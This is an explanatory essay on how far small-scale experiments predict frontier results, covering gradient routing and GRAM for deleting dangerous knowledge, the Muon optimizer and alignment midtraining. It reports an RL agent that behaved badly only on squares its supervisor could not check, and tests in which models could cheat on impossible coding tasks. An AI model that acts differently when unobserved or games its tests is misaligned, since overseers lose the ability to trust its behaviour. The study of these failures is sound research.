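A proper test would start with perhaps 30 changes to training whose effects on a language model are already known, including some that didn't help. A researcher would try each change on MNIST against a well-tuned baseline, then compare the MNIST ranking with the language model ranking. With 30 changes, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation between about −0.36 and 0.36 in 95% of cases, so the test could detect only a fairly strong relationship. The result would also apply only to similar changes. If MNIST results predicted which optimizers work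 well on language models, that would be little reason to trust them for unlearning methods.

Many safety methods are meant for systems more capable than any that exist yet. A researcher can train a billion-parameter model to check whether a ranking of datasets holds at that scale, but can't yet check whether a method prevents deception in one of these future systems. Until such systems exist, researchers can measure how well small experiments predict the behaviour of the largest available models, but must rely on an explanation of how a method works to judge whether it will work in more capable ones.

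## What must lie between an MNIST result and a frontier system?

Cloud's two conditions for presenting an MNIST result as evidence are a concrete application and a plausible argument, and a researcher can meet both without training a language model. But a plausible argument may be wrong, as it was for capsule networks, so researchers need to test it in stages. The stages are listed here roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

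1. Name the application and the structure that the method exploits. Otherwise nobody can say what success on digits would imply about anything else.
2. Compare the method with a baseline that someone has tuned equally carefully, in case the gain comes from the settings.
3. Try a second domain, in case the method depends on something peculiar to digits.
4. Train small language models, in case it fails on text or in transformers.
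5. Repeat the experiment at several sizes and report the trend, in case the benefit shrinks as models grow.
6. Measure the cost in computation and lost abilities, in case the benefit isn't worth it.
7. Test the method in a production training pipeline, in case later stages of training undo it.

For the first stage, *Omniscaling to MNIST* suggests asking what the method relies on. That might be the sparsity of language, a model's bias towards behaviour it saw in pretraining, or a general fact about how networks learn. The researcher should then ask how likely this is to hold in AI systems that could cause a catastrophe.

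Gradient routing, which began on MNIST, has been through most of these stages.

### Sending digits to different halves of a code

In ordinary training, any example can change any parameter, so what a language model learns about virology is mixed with everything else it learns. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposes choosing in advance which part of the network will learn about a subject, so that a developer can later delete that part.

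The researcher labels some of the training data and assigns each label a mask, a set of numbers that controls how strongly examples with that label train each part of the network. The network makes its predictions as usual, and the mask takes effect only when the training program sends the error backwards. For a hidden unit with activation *a* and mask value *m*, the program replaces *a* with

*m* × *a* + (1 − *m*) × stop(*a*),

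where stop(*a*) has the same value as *a* but blocks the gradient. The total is always *a*, so the prediction stays the same, but the gradient that reaches the unit is *m* times its normal size. If *m* is 0, the weights leading into that unit learn nothing from the example.

For the MNIST experiment, Cloud and colleagues used an autoencoder. Its encoder turned each image into a code of 32 numbers, and its decoder turned the code back into an image. They used images of the digits 0 to 4 to train only the top 16 numbers of the code, and images of 5 to 9 to train only the bottom 16. The loss included a sparsity penalty, which pushes the numbers in the code towards zero and encourages the two halves to specialise.

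To check the result, the researchers trained two more decoders, each of which received only half of the code and could not influence it. The main decoder rebuilt all ten digits from the full code. The decoder given the bottom half rebuilt 5 to 9, but produced nearly the same image for any digit from 0 to 4. Results barely varied over 20 runs. This separation was not guaranteed, because an ordinary autoencoder trained on only one of these groups of digits also produces codes from which a decoder can rebuild the other group quite well.

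The extra decoders learned from the start to work with half the code, so they could show where the information was, but not whether the main decoder would still work if someone deleted the other half. This matters because a developer who wants to delete a model's knowledge of virology needs the rest of the model to keep working.

Cloud and colleagues also applied gradient routing to a classifier of small colour photographs and to reinforcement learning. In the reinforcement learning experiment, an agent on a five-by-five grid was supposed to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost. The supervisor could check only some squares, and the agent could see which ones. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to avoid ghosts on checked squares and seek out nearby ghosts on unchecked ones. With gradient routing, checked episodes trained separate diamond and ghost modules, and the researchers then used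 only the diamond module. With 5% of squares checked, this agent did about as well as agents trained by the other methods with six times as much checking.

### Trees, then viruses

The first language model in these unlearning experiments had 28 million parameters and learned from simple children's stories. Cloud and colleagues wanted it to forget stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, which made up 20% of the training data. They added hidden units, routed selected words from the forest stories to them, deleted the units after training, and then briefly trained the model on other stories to repair the damage.

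The obvious alternative to gradient routing is data filtering, which removes the unwanted stories before training. When every unwanted story was labeled, filtering was the most robust method against retraining on 64 of them. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of the unwanted ability than filtering did.

Cloud and colleagues attribute this to an effect they call absorption. Training on labelled examples gives the chosen units features that also help to predict similar unlabelled text. Those units then reduce the error on that text, which leaves less error to train the rest of the network. Gradient routing exploits absorption, which does not obviously require a large model. Filtering lacks this protection, because any story the filter misses trains the whole network.

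The routed model also became worse at ordinary stories, and the damage grew with the amount of data routed.

In a larger test, on a model with 700 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 hidden units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those units raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on general text. The researchers then trained the model for 32 steps on general text to repair it, and tried to restore the lost knowledge by training on two virology examples. Afterwards, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on virology text and 0.03 above on general text, increases in perplexity of about 20% and 3%. The virology knowledge was therefore harder to restore, but deletion alone was much less selective than the digit experiment might suggest.

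### When masking made the model worse

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, tested a strict form of gradient masking on a related problem. They mixed 100 children's stories, each repeated 128 times, with 20,000 others. They wanted the model to learn general English from all the stories without memorising the repeated ones. The repeated stories could train only one group of hidden units, and the other stories could train only the rest.

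Even with all its units in place, the resulting model predicted new stories much less well than an ordinary model, because the general units had learned nothing from the repeated stories. Deleting the memorisation units made its predictions even worse, and the harm from deleting them grew as training continued. All the units contribute to a prediction, so the general units had adjusted to the memorisation units even though they never trained on the repeated stories directly. Ghosal and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simple two-layer network. Dropout was designed to prevent the same kind of dependence between units.

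Their alternative trains the shared units on every story and assigns each story a fixed subset of the memorisation units, which are active for that story and mostly inactive for others. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, deleting the memorisation units at least halved the gap in loss between repeated and unseen stories, and the models still predicted new text about as well as ordinary models.

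This result counts against assuming that gradient masks produce parts that a developer can cleanly remove. It is weaker evidence against using them to remove a subject such as virology, because the repeated stories had the same vocabulary and style as the others, so the masks had no distinct subject to isolate. But units can come to depend on each other whatever the subject, and the digit experiment could not reveal this because its extra decoders never had to work after a deletion.

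### Two redesigns

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) changed both where the mask acts and how the model trains on general text. The original mask blocks the error signal at a hidden unit. This also disturbs learning in earlier layers, and an example can still change the weights that lead out of the unit. The new version, selective gradient masking, calculates all gradients normally and then discards the updates to any weight the example is not supposed to train. When the model trains on text labeled as general, the method also switches off the removable units, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. This directly addresses the dependence that Ghosal and colleagues found.

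The researchers first trained models on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. To measure leakage, they asked how much Spanish text an ordinary model would need in order to learn as much Spanish as remained after deletion. In one run with 64 million parameters, 144 million tokens of Spanish had no label, and the remaining knowledge matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was

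965,000/144,000,000 ≈ 0.0067,

or less than 1%. For a filter that misses the same text it is 100% by definition.

Leakage fell steadily as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, but that is only an eightfold range. English and Spanish are also easier to tell apart than virology and the rest of biology.

The most realistic test involved removing biology knowledge from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. Shilov and colleagues compared their method with a filter that removed biology articles and a stricter one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. For any given loss on general text, their method left the model worse at biology than either filter did. Restoring the knowledge by further training took 350 steps, the same as after strict filtering, compared with 50 after a conventional unlearning method.

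Training took about 5–6% more computation to reach the same general performance. If that percentage stayed the same at the scale of Grok 4, the extra computation would cost $25–30 million, based on the estimated price of Grok 4's training run.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) addresses a more ambitious application. A vetted biosecurity laboratory might need a model that understands virology, while the public version should lack that knowledge. Filtering the training data would require a separate training run for each version. The paper's method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), instead adds a small group of hidden units to every layer for each sensitive subject. With four such modules that can each be switched on or off, one training run produces 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model.

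GRAM enforces separation less strictly than the digit experiment. On virology text, training always updates the virology module and sometimes also updates the general weights (half the time in the main experiment). On general text, training switches on a random module in a fifth of batches, so that the general weights work with or without a module.

Roland and colleagues measure performance with a compute ratio, the fraction of its training an ordinary model needed to reach the same loss. A ratio of 0.6 means that a model performs as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. Removing one topic from a 26-million-parameter model trained on children's stories gave a ratio of 0.61 on that topic, compared with 0.65 for a model trained without it. Neither ratio is close to zero because the other stories teach most of the English needed to predict stories on that topic.

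The next model had 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. The toughest comparison was with a model trained only on general text, to which Roland and colleagues added a removable LoRA module for each subject. With complete labels, LoRA performed about as well as GRAM. If these were the only results, a developer would have little reason to choose GRAM, which is more complicated.

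GRAM did better than LoRA and filtering when half of the data had no labels. Its ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both of the others, which is further evidence of absorption. It also worked better with several modules switched on at once. But Roland and colleagues removed the labels at random, and a real classifier would probably make systematic mistakes, such as missing virology written in unusual language.

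They then trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Removing the virology module put larger models further behind ordinary models of the same size. In absolute terms, though, larger models were still better at the subjects they were meant to have forgotten, which matters more to a developer worried about what a model can help someone do. Larger models also resisted retraining better, but the attack used about half a million tokens at every size, which was less relative to the original training data for larger models.

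The evidence is thinnest for the largest models, because Roland and colleagues trained only one of each kind at 2 and 5 billion parameters. GRAM's score on retained virology was unexpectedly high at 5 billion parameters. They attribute this to its hyperparameters and mark their guess at the normal value on the graph.

### What was left of the digit experiment

The idea that labels can control where a network learns carried over from the digit autoencoder to the model with 5 billion parameters, but most of the design around it changed. Small removable modules replaced the equal halves, and selective gradient masking moved the mask from activations to weight updates. The later methods drop the sparsity penalty and prepare the general weights during training for a module to be removed. Researchers also replaced the extra decoders with a harsher check, deleting the module and then trying to retrain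 the lost ability.

The digit experiment was good evidence that the idea deserved further work. But researchers needed language models to find out that deletion damaged the 700-million-parameter model, and that LoRA did just as well when labels were complete.

The largest GRAM model is about 2,000 times smaller than Nesov's lower guess for the biggest models of 2026. Its developers judged it by how well it predicted text, and did not give it the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that nobody has tested GRAM at frontier scale or in a production pipeline, and that the company is not sure it will ever use GRAM. It also warns that some dangerous knowledge may be too closely tied to useful knowledge for any method to separate them.

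### An optimizer that reached large models

Muon, which many developers now use in place of AdamW for most of a model's weights, was first tested on small photographs and small language models. Adam adjusts each weight separately, whereas Muon treats the weights between two layers as a single matrix. A mathematical procedure called singular value decomposition writes the averaged gradient *M* as

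*M* = *P*Σ*Q*ᵀ,

where *P* and *Q* describe a set of independent patterns of change and Σ lists their strengths. Muon discards the strengths and updates the weights in proportion to *PQ*ᵀ.

For example, suppose the gradient of a 2×2 weight matrix has rows (5.05, 4.95) and (4.95, 5.05). It combines a strong pattern, in which all four weights change together, with a pattern a hundred times weaker, in which the diagonal weights change one way and the other two the opposite way. Adam's first step changes all four weights by the same amount, so the weak pattern disappears. Muon gives both patterns equal strength, so they reinforce each other on the diagonal and cancel elsewhere, and only the diagonal weights change.

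Muon came out of a public contest to train a small GPT-style model as quickly as possible, according to varunneal, who has written about refinements to it. PyPI's page for the optimizer says that Muon cut the record time for reaching 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds on one graphics processor, and improved the speed record for matching the smallest version of GPT-2 by a factor of 1.35. Such a contest partly solves the problem of weak baselines, because rivals can enter a better-tuned version of the existing method. Keller Jordan, the first author of the work that introduced Muon, has said that he trusts only these contests, known as speedruns, when judging new optimizers.

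Muon needed two changes before it suited large models. *MuonAll* (2025) describes how Liu and colleagues at Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, added weight decay and adjusted the size of the updates. The second change follows from the mathematics. In an *m* × *n* matrix, the typical entry of *PQ*ᵀ has size

1/√max(*m*, *n*),

which is 1/32 for a matrix with 1,024 rows and columns but 1/64 for one with 4,096. Weights in large matrices would therefore change less at each step. *MeqMuon* (2026) gives Moonshot's correction, which multiplies the update by 0.2√max(*m*, *n*) and so makes the typical change the same for matrices of every size. A contest held at one model size would not have exposed this problem, since entrants could compensate with the learning rate.

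With these changes, Moonshot trained Moonlight on 5.7 trillion tokens. Moonlight has 16 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active at a time. Moonshot then used Muon for its much larger Kimi K2, and other Chinese developers used Muon for GLM 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4.

### How much faster, and at what size?

Muon's GitHub page advertises a gain of over 30% in sample efficiency, and some papers claim that their new optimizers double training speed. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that many of these papers took the settings for their AdamW baseline from OpenAI's GPT-3 recipe. Tuning only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. An optimizer that doubled the speed of the untuned baseline might therefore be no faster than tuned AdamW.

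One study tuned eleven optimizers separately and compared them in models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. The best ones needed no more than 29% fewer tokens than well-tuned AdamW to reach a given loss (a 1.4-fold speedup), and this saving fell to about 9% (1.1-fold) at the largest size. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports savings of 10–15% in models with 0.1 to 4 billion parameters, so the two studies disagree more about small models than about large ones.

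The ranking also depended on training details. Muon was the best optimizer for the usual amount of data, but two others overtook it when the models trained on at least eight times as much. Optimizers could swap places near the end of a run, as the learning rate fell, so a researcher who compared them earlier could pick the wrong one. Another research group ranked Muon below two variants of AdamW. Wen and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the other group's smaller batches (fewer tokens per training step).

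If the decline from 1.4 to 1.1 continued, Muon would offer no advantage in a frontier model. But a trend can also help researchers find and fix a fault, as Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) tried to do in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*. In a transformer with normalisation layers, the direction of many weight matrices matters more than their overall size. If we think of the weights as an arrow, a sideways step of length 1 turns an arrow of length 10 by about 5.7 degrees, but one of length 20 by only 2.9 degrees. Weight decay controls the arrow's length indirectly, so the speed at which it turns depends on several settings. The new version of Muon keeps both the arrow and the step at fixed lengths.

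In models with 1.2 billion parameters, this version had a speed advantage of 20–30%, compared with about 10% for ordinary Muon, and the advantage grew with longer training. It also beat AdamW in a model with 8 billion parameters, but that was a single comparison with hand-picked settings.

Nobody outside the companies knows how much Muon saves in their largest models. Moonshot would have had to train Kimi K2 a second time with AdamW to measure the savings directly. Models pretrained with Muon might also perform worse after finetuning in some cases. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) reports that whether Muon or AdamW gives better results after finetuning depends on the amount of pretraining data.

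Even so, Muon was much easier to evaluate than gradient routing. Muon is meant to lower the training loss for less money, and a developer can measure the loss in a model of any size. Gradient routing is meant to stop a future model from helping someone build a weapon. A digit autoencoder has no such ability to remove, and Shilov and colleagues considered even their Wikipedia model too small for meaningful tests of dangerous abilities.

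### Does the effect last through later training?

A method that works in pretraining can still fail in a finished product, because developers keep changing the model afterwards. OpenAI tested this for a safety method called alignment midtraining. The training data for language models includes many stories about AI systems that deceive people or escape human control, and some researchers worry that models learn to behave the same way. Alignment midtraining adds a stage between pretraining and later training, in which developers train the model on invented documents about AI systems that behave well. Tice and colleagues reported in 2026 that such documents improved models' behaviour and that documents about badly behaved AI systems made it worse.

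For OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), the researchers took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's own reasoning models, and made three versions:

1. One read 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which AI systems behave well.
2. One read the same number of documents in which they behave badly.
3. One skipped this stage.

All three versions then went through post-training that imitated OpenAI's production process, with finetuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning. The researchers left out safety training so that it would not obscure the effect of the documents. The three versions scored similarly on science questions and programming problems, so the extra documents did not obviously reduce ability.

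On multiple-choice questions about situations like those in the documents, the three versions ranked as expected, with the one trained on documents about good behaviour doing best and the one trained on documents about bad behaviour doing worst. The differences were smaller than in the earlier study, where models gave the better answer about 75% of the time after training on good behaviour and 60% after training on bad behaviour. The differences were smaller still on questions drawn from an AI safety textbook.

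In more realistic conversations, the good and bad documents had similar effects on most tests. Both versions did at least as well as the one trained on neither, and the version trained on documents about bad behaviour did best on a test of concern for human well-being. The three versions' average scores did not differ significantly on agentic tests, such as impossible programming tasks that could be passed only by cheating. Outside the multiple-choice questions, reinforcement learning affected behaviour more than the documents did.

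If the researchers had compared only training on the good documents with training on no documents, the better scores in conversation would have looked like a success. But the documents about bad behaviour helped about as much, so the improvement may come from training on any documents about AI alignment, whether they show good or bad behaviour.

OpenAI describes the findings as preliminary. Each version was trained only once, and 340 million tokens may be too few. Different documents might work better, and so might introducing them during pretraining. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against the general idea of shaping a model's expectations, but fairly strong evidence that success on questions close to the training documents doesn't guarantee better behaviour elsewhere after further training.

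GRAM needs a similar test. Roland and colleagues do not know whether instruction tuning and reinforcement learning would strengthen or weaken the separation between its modules. To find out, a developer could post-train a GRAM model, delete the virology module, try to restore the knowledge, and compare the results with those from a filtered model given the same post-training. The test would be worth running on a model with a few billion parameters before anyone paid for a frontier run. Even then, the result may not carry over to a frontier model. The method that automated researchers developed on small Qwen models made no measurable difference to Claude Sonnet 4.

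| Stage | Gradient routing and its successors | Muon | Alignment midtraining | What remained unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application and structure | Removing dangerous knowledge, through absorption | Cheaper training, by treating weights as matrices | Better behaviour, through expectations learned from text | Whether dangerous knowledge is separable from useful knowledge |
| Tuned baseline | LoRA about equal with full labels, worse with half | At most 1.4 times as fast as AdamW | Bad documents about as helpful as good ones in conversation | Whether GRAM's lead survives realistic labelling errors |
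| Second domain | Worked on photographs and a grid game | Set speed records on photographs and text | No consistent effect on agent tasks | Which other documents might change agents' behaviour |
| Small language models | Removed story topics, with some general damage | Fewer tokens needed | Earlier study found 75% against 60% good answers | Whether low loss reflects the abilities that matter |
| Several sizes | Relative removal improved up to 5 billion parameters | Lead shrank to 1.1, then recovered in a new version | Not reported | Whether any of these trends continue to frontier scale |
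| Cost | 5–6% more computation for selective gradient masking | Saves computation, with possible effects on finetuning | No clear loss on two ability tests | The cost in a frontier model |
| Production pipeline | Not tested | Used for Kimi K2, GLM 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4 | Effect mostly faded in an imitation pipeline | Whether GRAM's separation survives post-training, and how much Muon saves in the largest models |
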